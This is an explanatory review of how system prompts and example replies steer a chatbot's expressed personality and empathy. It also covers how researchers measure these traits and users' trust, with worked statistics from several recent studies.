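# How prompts shape the personality and empathy of chatbots, and how users respond

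## What a prompt can set, and how personality, empathy and trust are measured

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. The company that trains the model gives it a default way of speaking. A developer who builds a product on the model can change this by writing a few paragraphs of instructions, without further training, so the same model can sound brisk in one product and sympathetic in another.

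Some researchers who study this kind of steering test whether the model's text takes on the requested character. Others have people use the chatbot and record whether they trust it more, see less risk in relying on it, tell it more or follow its advice. Both groups take most of their terms from human psychology, and those terms don't fit machines perfectly.

### How a prompt changes a reply

When a user sends a message, the application adds it to a longer text that it sends to the model. This text usually begins with the system prompt, which the developer writes to tell the model how to behave and which users usually do not see. In-context examples, which are sample exchanges for the model to imitate, may follow. Researchers call a prompt with a few of these examples "few-shot". The conversation so far comes next, and the new message comes last. Markers in the text show the source of each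 part.

From this whole text the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Each token of the reply is thus a draw from

P(next token | system prompt, examples, conversation, message, reply so far).

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A prompt leaves the weights fixed and changes only the text the model conditions on, which is enough to change its replies. After an instruction to be apologetic and hesitant, the opening "I'm so sorry" becomes far more likely than "Our data show", and once that apology is in the text, further apologies become more likely. Examples work the same way. If three sample replies each begin by naming the user's worry, the next reply will probably begin that way too, even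 if no instruction mentions worries. The application normally includes the system prompt again at every turn, so its influence lasts beyond the first reply, though it can fade over a long conversation (persona drift).

Even a short prompt can considerably change how a chatbot replies. An OpenAI guide for developers offers an "efficient" personality whose prompt forbids greetings, opinions, emojis and closing remarks. With that prompt, a request for a tomato soup grocery list produced only the list. Prompts written for research are often much more detailed. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a charity fundraiser called Alex in eight versions, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The prompts told the submissive Alex to favour the pronoun "I" and ask many questions, and the authoritative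 Alex to favour "we" and ask none.

### Default persona, developer's prompt and user's settings

Even without a system prompt, a model has a default persona from its training. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described this default in February 2025 as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". A study that compares a "warm" prompt with no prompt may therefore be comparing two warm chatbots, and a small difference between them is weak evidence about the effects of warmth.

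Users can often add their own preferences by choosing a ready-made personality or saving standing instructions, and these may conflict with the developer's prompt. OpenAI resolves such conflicts by ranking whose instructions take priority in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within limits set by OpenAI, and users direct the model within limits set by the developer. Rules about tone and style are the weakest kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats them as defaults that a developer or user can change even by implication, whereas only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness.

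The developer's prompt normally overrides the user's settings for the chatbot's manner, and both override the default persona. If a bank's prompt insists on formality, for example, its assistant should make few jokes, even with a customer who likes them. But developers often let the user choose. OpenAI's sample "professional" prompt asks for business usage "unless explicitly directed otherwise by the user".

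OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. It dropped most of the detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the order of authority as "fundamentally unchanged". The Model Spec describes one company's intentions, and OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully match them.

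### The traits and the two kinds of empathy

The Big Five are the personality traits most used in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person can score anywhere from low to high on each. When researchers apply them to a chatbot, they mean expressed traits, which are the ones that readers or tests find in its text. Researchers need not assume that the chatbot has an inner character.

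The concepts of warmth (friendly intent) and competence (ability) come from research on how people judge each other. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, wrote both into prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0. In a separate set of prompts, they varied cognitive empathy, which shows an understanding of the other person's situation and point of view, and affective empathy, which expresses a sharing of their feelings.

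The invented replies below all answer a user who has just failed a driving test for the second time. Each shows the high end of its dimension.

| Dimension | Meaning | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, imagination | "What if you narrated the whole route aloud, like a nature documentary?" |
| Conscientiousness | Order, diligence | "List the faults, practise the two worst this week, then rebook." |
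| Extraversion | Sociability, energy | "Right, let's get you back on the road! Tell me everything!" |
| Agreeableness | Cooperation, consideration | "Of course you're annoyed. We can tackle this whichever way suits you." |
| Neuroticism | Proneness to worry and distress | "Oh no, I was afraid of this, and next time could go wrong too." |
| Warmth | Friendly intent | "I'm glad you told me, and I'm rooting for you." |
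| Competence | Ability | "Look at the serious faults first, since minor ones rarely decide the result." |
| Cognitive empathy | Grasping the other's view | "After two attempts you may be wondering whether a third is worth the money." |
| Affective empathy | Expressing a shared feeling | "My heart sank when I read that." |

The dimensions overlap. Most readers would also find the agreeable and affective replies warm. Definitions can also overlap with the outcome under study. The prompt that Kadambi and colleagues used lists trustworthiness as a mark of warmth. This makes any finding that warmth raises trust harder to interpret, because they had also instructed the chatbot to respond in a trustworthy manner.

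### The trait requested, the trait expressed and the trait perceived

A prompt may ask for a submissive chatbot but produce text that is only slightly submissive, and users may not notice it. Genç and colleagues checked the prompt, the text and users' perceptions separately, which few experimenters do.

To see what the text expressed, they generated ten conversations of ten turns with each version of Alex, always giving it the same neutral line, "tell me more". They then ran the 800 replies through LIWC, a program that counts words by psychological category. Optimism and pessimism came through clearly, with a correlation of 0.99 between the prompted attitude and the overall tone of the words. The rational versions used more numbers and fewer emotional words. Authority had little effect on the wording. Submissive versions said "I" more, but authoritative ones did not score reliably higher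 on expressions of certainty or on "we".

The researchers then ran a manipulation check, which tests whether participants notice the difference that the experimenters meant to create. After a three-minute chat, 193 participants tried to name the traits of the version of Alex they had met, and "I am not sure" counted as a wrong answer. They identified attitude correctly in 88.6 per cent of cases, reasoning style in 73.6 per cent and authority in 59.1 per cent. Some combinations of traits were harder to recognise. Only about a quarter of participants recognised submissiveness when Alex was also optimistic, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident, and fewer than half recognised rationality when Alex was also pessimistic.

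In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, prompts for one kind of empathy also changed ratings of other qualities. They set each quality at a minimal, medium or maximal level in the prompt, and 115 people rated the resulting chatbots from 1 to 7. Going from minimal to maximal cognitive empathy raised ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, while the same change in affective empathy raised them by 0.46. The cognitive-empathy prompt had a larger effect on ratings of competence, which rose by 0.80 points. So when users in an experiment feel differently about a chatbot prompted for cognitive empathy, the reason may be that it seems more competent.

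### Trust as a rating and trust as an act

Several experiments measure trust with the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a questionnaire that Gulati, Sousa and Lamas introduced in *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale* (2019). Genç and colleagues used a version with twelve statements, three for each of four parts, and participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Benevolence is the belief that the system will act in the user's interest. Competence is the belief that it does its job well. Perceived risk is how strongly the user feels that relying on it could do harm ("It is risky to interact with the Conversational Agent"). General trust is the user's readiness to depend on the system and what it tells them.

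*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the scale's originators, uses a revised version with nine statements. It replaces general trust with structural assurance, the belief that laws and technical safeguards protect the user. Researchers subtract each risk answer from 6, so that a high number always means more trust, and then average all nine. Suppose someone gives a chatbot 4 on both competence items, 4 on both risk items and 3 on everything else. The risk answers become 2s, and the average is exactly 3. Someone who answers 3 throughout gets the same score, although the first person finds the chatbot competent and dangerous and the second has no opinion. Separate scores for each part would show this difference. Readers also need to check how a study scores risk, because Genç and colleagues don't reverse it, so their higher numbers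 mean more danger.

Beltrão and colleagues propose that an average score of 2.30 or lower means too little trust and 3.61 or higher means too much. They derived these limits from surveys about police facial recognition and biometric payment, in which people watched a short video, then rated their trust and described it in words. They did not compare the answers with how reliable the systems were. The upper limit is roughly the score at which people say they trust a system completely, and whether that is too much depends on the system.

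Behavioural trust is trust that a person shows by acting on it. In the trust game that economists use, one player receives a sum, for example €10, and may give any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the partner decides how much to return. The amount the first player gives measures trust, because they lose it if the partner keeps everything. People who only rate their trust risk no money, and they can be wrong about what they would do. Beltrão and colleagues say it is uncertain how far a disposition to trust carries over into behaviour.

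Ratings and actions can even point in opposite directions. In the main experiment by Genç and colleagues, with 360 participants, people rated the pessimistic versions of Alex as less trustworthy but offered the charity slightly more money, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The money was imaginary. The question began "Imagine you have €10 to spare", so the choice falls somewhere between a rating and an action.

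### Reading the numbers

Experimenters use different rating scales, so they often standardise the differences between groups. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within the groups. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 per cent of the higher-scoring group scores above the other group's average.

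Some papers report a "d" that is not the usual Cohen's d. Kadambi and colleagues report that going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points, with d = 0.40. A Cohen's d of 0.40 would require a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, but the standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot exceed about 3. Their figure equals the test statistic t divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom (8.97 / √497), so it is not comparable with an ordinary Cohen's d.

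Variance explained is the share of the variation in people's scores that a factor accounts for, from 0 to 1. Papers report it as R², η² or ε². The values look small even for effects that matter. For example, a d of 0.5 between two groups of equal size corresponds to about 6 per cent. In the Alex experiment, the three prompted qualities together explained about 2 per cent of the variance in general trust. The rest came from other factors, including who the participants were and how their chats went.

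Differences between percentages are measured in percentage points. Participants recognised Alex's attitude 88.6 per cent of the time and its authority 59.1 per cent of the time, a gap of 29.5 percentage points. The first figure is also 50 per cent higher than the second, but putting it that way makes the same gap sound larger.

A null result means an experiment did not detect a difference. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if the prompt had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in twenty. The differences in donations across the eight versions of Alex had a p-value of 0.07, and the researchers write in the abstract that the agent's composite personality "did not affect participants' decisions". That claim is stronger than the data support, because they chose their sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting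 a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed a small one. To show that there was no effect, they would need a confidence interval (the range of true differences compatible with the data) narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters, perhaps 50 cents out of the €10.

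## Prompting for personality traits: questionnaire and text tests

Researchers can test a personality prompt without users by giving the prompted model a questionnaire written for people, or by having it write something and scoring the text. They learn whether the model expresses the requested trait, but not whether a user would notice it.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues developed detailed versions of both tests in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, first posted in 2023. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The journal article covers 18 models, the newest of which is a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its figures describe models that are several generations old.

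### Giving the questionnaires to a model

The main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, 60 for each of the Big Five traits. The respondent rates how accurate each statement is, from 1 to 5. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) is shorter, with 44 statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". On both, researchers reverse the ratings of statements that describe the opposite of a trait, then average all the ratings for that trait to get its score.

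The researchers put every statement to each model in 1,250 different frames, because a single run could not show whether a trait score depended on the phrasing. Each frame combined one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes"), one of five lead-ins (such as "Thinking about the statement,") and one of five wordings of the rating scale. They presented each statement on its own, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and took the most probable rating as the model's answer. They also included other scales, such as those for mood, aggression and creativity, for a total of 419 statements and 523,750 answers per model.

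For the statistics, each frame counts as one respondent. The researchers first checked reliability, which is whether statements about the same trait get matching answers. The best-known measure is Cronbach's alpha, for a test of k statements:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements / variance of the total score)

α is close to 1 when the ratings rise and fall together from frame to frame, because their total then varies far more than the individual ratings do, and it is about 0 when the ratings vary independently. GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the five traits. Llama 2 70B, trained only to continue text, scored no higher than 0.07 on any trait, while the version further trained to follow instructions scored between 0.81 and 0.93.

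A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If the two questionnaires are valid, their scores for the same trait should agree. These scores correlated at 0.90 on average for GPT-4o and at 0.00 for the raw Llama 2 70B. Scores for different traits should correlate much less, and the researchers wanted an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. The gap was 0.48 for GPT-4o but only 0.28 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose scores on different traits tended to rise and fall together. Trait scores should also correlate with the other scales as they do in people, for example high agreeableness with low aggression. Instruction-trained models mostly passed this check, and larger ones often did better.

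"Reliable" here means that when a frame shifts one answer about extraversion, it shifts the others the same way. A high α does not mean that the framing made no difference. α depends on differences between frames, so a model that gave identical answers in all 1,250 frames would leave no variance to analyse.

### Setting a trait at one of nine levels

To write the trait prompts, the researchers started from a list of adjectives that psychologists had found to mark the Big Five in English. They extended it to 104 adjectives in 52 opposed pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative". They then set the strength with the qualifiers that questionnaires use in their answer scales. With three of the pairs for extraversion, the nine levels look like this:

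| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely introverted, extremely silent, extremely timid |
| 2 | very introverted, very silent, very timid |
| 3 | introverted, silent, timid |
| 4 | a bit introverted, a bit silent, a bit timid |
| 5 | neither introverted nor extraverted, neither silent nor talkative, neither timid nor bold |
| 6 | a bit extraverted, a bit talkative, a bit bold |
| 7 | extraverted, talkative, bold |
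| 8 | very extraverted, very talkative, very bold |
| 9 | extremely extraverted, extremely talkative, extremely bold |

The full prompt tells the model to respond in a way that matches a description, which combines one of the 50 self-descriptions, such as one about gardening and baking pies, with the adjectives after "I'm". The prompt ends with a statement to rate, such as "I am the life of the party". After all 300 statements, the researchers compute the trait scores and repeat the test at another level. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02, almost the lowest possible, at level 1 to 4.90 at level 9.

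The researchers combined five traits, nine levels and 50 self-descriptions into 2,250 prompts, which they ran on twelve models. They compared the requested level with the resulting score using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rank orders. In eleven models, ρ averaged 0.80 or more across the traits, and for GPT-4o it was at least 0.96 on every trait. Scores for traits that the prompt did not mention mostly stayed the same, although conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted somewhat.

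Because ρ depends only on order, it can be high even when the prompt has little effect. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model, reached 0.80 for extraversion, but its median score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10, so prompting it for extreme extraversion produced a middling score. The difference between the medians at levels 1 and 9, which can be at most 4 points, is more informative.

| Model | Extraversion, level 1 to level 9 | Average distance, one trait prompted | Average distance, all five prompted |
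|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.07 to 4.98 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 to 4.90 | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1.07 to 4.72 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.38 to 4.43 | 2.46 | 0.98 |

The last column comes from an experiment in which every prompt set all five traits at once, each to one extreme or the other. Control was much weaker, and Llama 2-Chat 13B still had a median neuroticism of 3.79 when prompted for extremely low neuroticism. The adjectives for one trait probably interfere with the others. "Timid", for example, is meant to lower extraversion but also sounds anxious. This experiment is more relevant to product developers because a persona normally involves several traits. The charity fundraiser Alex had three qualities in each version.

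### Scoring what the model writes

A model could do well on these tests by matching the adjectives in its prompt to similar words in the questionnaire. To check whether the trait also appeared in ordinary writing, Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model from each of four families write Facebook status updates in character, using the same 2,250 descriptions. Most of the models wrote up to 500 updates per description. The researchers scored the text with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that predicts a person's Big Five traits from social media posts.

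The requested trait level correlated with the text's score at 0.68 on average for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The weakest correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM. Questionnaire scores and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

The comparison with people favours the models because the prompts spread the simulated writers evenly from one extreme to the other, while most real people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider spread raises a correlation. The prompt's adjectives also affect both the questionnaire and text scores. At the highest level of neuroticism, the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's updates included "depressed" and "nervous", both on the researchers' list of adjectives for that trait. "Hate" and "annoying" were also frequent but are not on the list, so the model did more than repeat its prompt. A stricter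 test would delete the prompt's adjectives from the text before scoring it.

Status updates are also an easy case because people write them about themselves, which leaves far more room for personality than answering a question about a tax form.

### Other ways to write the prompt

Graded adjectives are only one format. These invented examples all request high extraversion:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
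| Plain label | "You are an extraverted person." |
| Word list | "You are sociable, lively and outgoing." |
| Description | "You love meeting people and feel at your best in a crowd." |
| Numeric score | "Extraversion means being outgoing, energetic and sociable. Your extraversion is 90 out of 100." |
| Named persona | "You are the host of a television game show." |

Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, tested prompts that define each trait, describe how it shows in behaviour and assign it a number. They raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten while holding the other four at 50, and had three open models of 8 to 25 billion parameters fill in questionnaires. The correlation between the assigned number and the questionnaire score was generally above 0.85.

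The number controlled a trait's strength less well when the description of the trait was brief. For openness in LLaMA3-8B, the correlation was 0.486 with a one-line definition and 0.823 with a description of each facet. But more detail did not help every model. For their later dialogue experiments, Cho and Cheong used the detailed prompt for LLaMA3-8B and the short one for the other two models, because those settings had reproduced the intended strength most accurately. They chose a scale from 0 to 10 for all three; the models did not follow a scale to 100 any more precisely.

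In a separate test on Alpaca-7B, an early open model, numeric prompts produced stronger traits than plain labels, word lists or descriptions for most of the Big Five. No format worked well for neuroticism. Cho and Cheong suggest this is because safety training discourages anxious and angry text. That can't be the whole explanation, because graded adjectives gave GPT-4o a median neuroticism score of 4.60. Other schemes cover traits outside the Big Five. *SAC* (2025), for instance, sets the intensity of sixteen narrower traits.

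A named persona is the shortest format and the least specific. "Game-show host" implies several traits without letting the developer set the level of each. Such characters may also shift with the topic of conversation. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real-world personas, and measured their personal values after conversations on different topics. In every model tested, the ranking of the characters on each value was less stable than it is among people.

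### How far scores move when the requested trait stays the same

A trait prompt is of limited use if the result also depends on details that should not matter. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects with a set of tests called PERSIST. The tests covered 25 open models of 1 to 685 billion parameters and produced over two million answers. They used the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. In most of the tests, the software always picked the most probable token, so an answer could change only if the input text changed.

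Researchers put the questions in 250 different orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and smaller models varied more. For comparison, nine answers of 4 and one of 5 have a standard deviation of 0.3.

Question order affects the answers because earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation and influence the next answer. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every statement separately, so order could not affect their results. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

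Tosato and colleagues also compared answers with and without the earlier part of the conversation. Keeping it made answers far more variable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but more consistent in the four larger models. Across 100 rewordings of each question, the larger models' answers varied more than they did from reordering alone, while the smaller models showed no detectable difference between the two. The researchers report the direction and statistical significance of both effects but give few effect sizes. According to research reviewed in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), reordering the answer options can also shift trait scores.

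Personas shifted the average scores in the expected directions. Compared with the helpful assistant persona, the Buddhist monk and teacher personas scored lower on neuroticism and the dark traits, and the teacher also scored higher on the desirable traits. Personas based on diagnostic criteria for antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia shifted scores in the opposite direction. The monk's answers also varied less than the assistant's, while the schizophrenia persona's varied more. That extra variation is hard to count as a failure of control, since a model playing a person with disordered thinking may be following its prompt.

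To the researchers' surprise, models generally gave more variable answers when they wrote out their reasoning first. This also happened in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which the team added for this comparison. The software chose tokens partly at random, and a long chain of reasoning gives chance more opportunities to change the answer.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is smaller than the gap between prompted levels of extraversion in GPT-4o, where nine levels spread over 3.88 points, or about half a point per level. A trait score on the BFI also averages eight to ten questions, which cancels some of the variation unless the errors all go in the same direction. Question order is therefore unlikely to make a model strongly prompted for extraversion score as an introvert, but it can blur neighbouring levels or reverse a small difference between two models. Tosato and colleagues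 go much further and suggest that current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", but their data come from questionnaires, in which the larger models were steadier.

### Prompting compared with training

Writing a prompt takes less data and computing than fine-tuning a model, and in an early comparison prompts also changed personality more. *Extroversion or Introversion?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways to change the personality of three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. Prompts produced the largest shifts, followed by fine-tuning on sample answers, then reinforcement learning (training that rewards answers with the desired trait), and finally further training on texts by people of a known personality type.

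Fine-tuning on sample answers had a higher success rate than prompting, meaning it more often moved the score past the midpoint towards the target. Fine-tuned personalities were also more stable when a later prompt requested the opposite trait, whereas prompted ones tended to change. Combining the two methods gave the best results on both measures.

The ranking is now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the test was the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types. Serapio-García and colleagues reject it as unreliable. The comparison also did not fully separate training from prompting, because the fine-tuned models learned to imitate sample answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced with a personality prompt.

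Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, argue that prompts produce superficial traits and sometimes caricature. Many prompts describe behaviour that makes no sense for a language model, such as being the life of the party, and take the description from the same questionnaires that are later used to test the result. *BIG5-CHAT* avoided these problems by starting from human writing.

Their material was 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its author's Big Five scores. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B for each trait, as an "expert" in how people high or low on it write. While a base model wrote a reply, they added the expert's preferences to its own before choosing each token:

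combined score of a token = base model's score + γ × expert's score

A larger γ gives the expert more influence. The researchers generated 100,000 short dialogues this way and fine-tuned models on them. On the BFI and a version of the IPIP-NEO, the fine-tuned models showed stronger traits than prompted ones, and the correlations between their traits were closer to those found in people.

Li and colleagues also compared the experts with a prompted GPT-4o-mini at finishing Facebook posts from the first five words. A classifier, a program trained to recognise high and low levels of each trait, identified the intended level in 80.4 per cent of the experts' posts and 59.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The gap overstates the weakness of prompting, because the classifier was trained on the same collection of posts as the experts. The classifier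 also judged each post alone, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues scored up to 500 updates per description. But users read a chatbot's replies one at a time, so a trait that takes hundreds of texts to detect may not matter much to them.

The newest comparison concerns continuous control, where a developer can request an extraversion score of 63 and get something close to it. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, replace the written prompt with a "soft prompt", a sequence of 64 vectors that a small network computes from the five requested scores. The vectors go before the conversation. The team trained the network on dialogues and questionnaire answers that matched the requested scores, and left the language model unchanged.

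The soft prompts made the conversation less natural. To repair this, the team had the model produce several candidate replies, and another model scored each one:

reward = naturalness − λ × error in the expressed traits

They then trained a small add-on to the model to prefer high-reward candidates. Naturalness alone would have favoured bland replies with no particular personality, and the error term counteracts this.

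On two questionnaires that the team had kept out of training, FATE-5's typical error was between 8.9 and 12.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always scores 50 would have an error of about 29 if the requested scores were spread evenly over the scale. The team reports that FATE-5 did substantially better than the four methods they compared it with, which included written prompts with numeric scores. FATE-5 had some advantage because it was trained to answer questionnaires, and one of the two new ones is a revision of the BFI used in training.

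Human raters saw a smaller difference when they judged which of two speakers in dialogues from Llama 3 8B had more of a given trait. They were right 73.3 per cent of the time with written prompts and 78.7 per cent with FATE-5. If the 984 evaluations were divided evenly among the five methods, each method received about 200, and the gap could be due to chance. The raters found the dialogues from written prompts the most natural, scoring them 74.4 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for FATE-5. A method that alters the model's internal activations made the traits about as recognisable as FATE-5 did but scored only 20.2 for naturalness.

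Language models judging the same kind of dialogue partly disagreed with the human raters. They rated FATE-5 slightly more natural than written prompts on Llama 3 8B but much less natural on Gemma 2 9B. A written prompt looks good enough for a chatbot that only needs to seem clearly outgoing or reserved. Soft prompts are more useful where exact trait levels matter, but they require access to the model's internals, which companies that offer models only as an online service usually do not provide.

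### What a questionnaire answered by a model can show

A person who agrees with the questionnaire item "I am the life of the party" draws on years of parties, but a model that has just received a prompt has no past behavior in that character to draw on. Its answer shows how the prompt changed the probabilities of the five possible ratings. How much that reveals depends on how much the question's wording differs from the prompt's.

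If the prompt contains "talkative" and the BFI then presents "I see myself as someone who is talkative", a high rating shows little more than word matching. A prompt full of adjectives such as "curious" and "imaginative" provides a more informative test if it raises the rating for preferring variety to routine, since the model then has to connect the trait with behaviour that the prompt did not mention. Agreement between two questionnaires is not conclusive, because both may overlap with the prompt. Training data may also include the items of well-known questionnaires, as Cho and colleagues point out.

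Questionnaires also may not reliably measure a model's default persona. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that recent models score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. These scores reflect socially desirable answers, and *Beyond Persona Prompting* notes that models tend to give such answers when the questions are recognisable as a personality test.

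The questionnaire answers also do not establish how the chatbot will act. Serapio-García warned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot may report being very agreeable "but behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks", and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) documented such a gap. Even the wording of replies may hardly change, as the word counts for the authoritative version of Alex showed. A developer can use a questionnaire to discard prompts that have no effect, but a better way to choose among the rest is to collect replies to real user messages and ask readers who have not seen the prompts which trait they find in each reply.

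## Prompting for empathy: instructions and example replies

Empathy is harder to prompt for than talkativeness, because a reply seems empathetic only if it fits what the user has just written. Developers try to elicit empathy with instructions, in-context examples or both.

### What the instructions contain

Empathy prompts mostly draw on four kinds of instruction. These invented lines show one of each:

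| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Empathy means showing that you understand what happened and why it matters to this person." |
| Acknowledging feelings | "Respond to the feeling before anything practical. Use the user's own word for it if there is one." |
| Advice and questions | "Ask no more than one question per reply. Check that the user wants advice before you give any." |
| Limits | "Don't claim feelings or experiences of your own. If the user may be in danger, give emergency contacts first." |

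Published prompts rarely have all four. Lee, Lim and Choi (2022), in *Does GPT-3 Generate Empathetic Dialogues?*, used a two-sentence prompt introducing an AI assistant that "empathizes with human experiences and feelings well". This describes a character without specifying how it should behave. Branch and Covaci (2026), in *Who Cares?*, instead instructed the model to acknowledge feelings before giving practical guidance, write in the first person, express care, present the conversation as a shared effort and be honest about its limitations as an AI system. Their prompt had no definition of empathy and no rule about when to hold back advice.

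The rules can also contradict each other. If a prompt asks for affective empathy but forbids the chatbot to claim feelings, the chatbot has to break one of the rules. For example, "My heart sank when I read that" claims a feeling, while "That sounds awful" avoids the claim but expresses empathy more weakly.

Suppose a user writes: "My manager tore my report apart in front of the whole team. I cried in the toilets and I don't know how to go back in tomorrow." The replies below are invented.

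| Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|
| No instruction | "I'm sorry that happened. Public criticism is hard. You could write down the specific points, ask your manager for a private meeting and get a good night's sleep." |
| Cognitive-empathy instruction | "It sounds as if the audience made it worse than the criticism itself. Tomorrow you have to face everyone who watched, and not just your manager." |
| Affective-empathy instruction | "Oh no, that hurts just to read. I'm so sorry you were in there crying on your own." |
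| Two in-context examples | "You had to sit there while everyone watched. Do you want to plan tomorrow morning, or just talk about today?" |

The first reply is already sympathetic because the default persona is. The prompt for the last reply contains two sample exchanges and no rules. In one, a tenant has to move out and the sample reply is "Two weeks to pack up nine years. What's worrying you most tonight?" In the other, a friend has forgotten the user's birthday and the reply is "You kept checking your phone all day. Do you want to tell her, or just be cross for a bit?" Both sample replies pick out one concrete detail, give no advice and end with a question, and the model follows the same pattern. It may also copy things the developer did not intend, such as replying in two sentences to someone who needs a long answer.

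### What one line of instruction changes

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three short instructions on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered 200 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Trained classifiers scored every reply from 0 to 2 for emotional reactions (warmth or concern), interpretations (understanding of the person's experience) and explorations (questions about it). Emotional reactions are close to affective empathy, and interpretations are close to cognitive empathy. Each cell gives the average scores for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, in that order.

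| Instruction | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 / 1.37 / 1.47 | 0.41 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.04 / 0.00 |
| "Respond empathetically to the seeker." | 1.24 / 1.59 / 1.79 | 0.55 / 0.61 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| "Acknowledge the seeker's feelings warmly and compassionately." | 1.39 / 1.56 / 1.60 | 0.32 / 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Reflect the situation, show understanding and ask one open-ended question | 1.02 / 0.90 / 1.34 | 0.39 / 0.13 / 0.16 | 1.22 / 1.70 / 1.51 |

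The request for a question had by far the largest effect. The instruction to "show understanding", which was in the same sentence, did not reliably raise the score for understanding, perhaps because it describes a result rather than something to write. The instruction about feelings raised emotional reactions, but in two of the models the plain request for empathy raised them more.

A length limit may partly explain why the other rows contain almost no questions. Without the request for a question, replies averaged 124 to 127 tokens in every model, which suggests that many were cut off before they reached any question at the end. Replies with the requested question were much shorter, at 69 to 94 tokens.

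Ha and colleagues also tried one-line personas and compared them with "You are a person". The "empathetic person" persona scored 0.10 to 0.18 points higher on emotional reactions, and the "cynical person" scored 0.39 to 0.74 points lower. The "psychotherapist" scored slightly lower than "You are a person" in all three models, so a developer who wants a warm counsellor can't rely on the job title.

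### How developers choose examples

The simplest way to choose in-context examples is to write a few good ones and use them in every conversation. The alternative is to keep a large collection of sample conversations and have software pick the most relevant ones for each new message. A sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the message and every stored sample into vectors. The software then compares the vectors:

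similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, which usually means that the texts have similar meanings. The samples with the highest values go into the prompt. Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* that choosing samples this way worked better than choosing them at random for tasks such as answering factual questions.

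Lee and colleagues adapted the method to empathy, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They drew examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. Each conversation comes with a one-sentence summary of the situation and one of 32 emotion labels. One version picked the conversations whose situations were most similar to the user's. The other did the same, but only among conversations with the same emotion label. Both put the most similar example last, next to the user's message.

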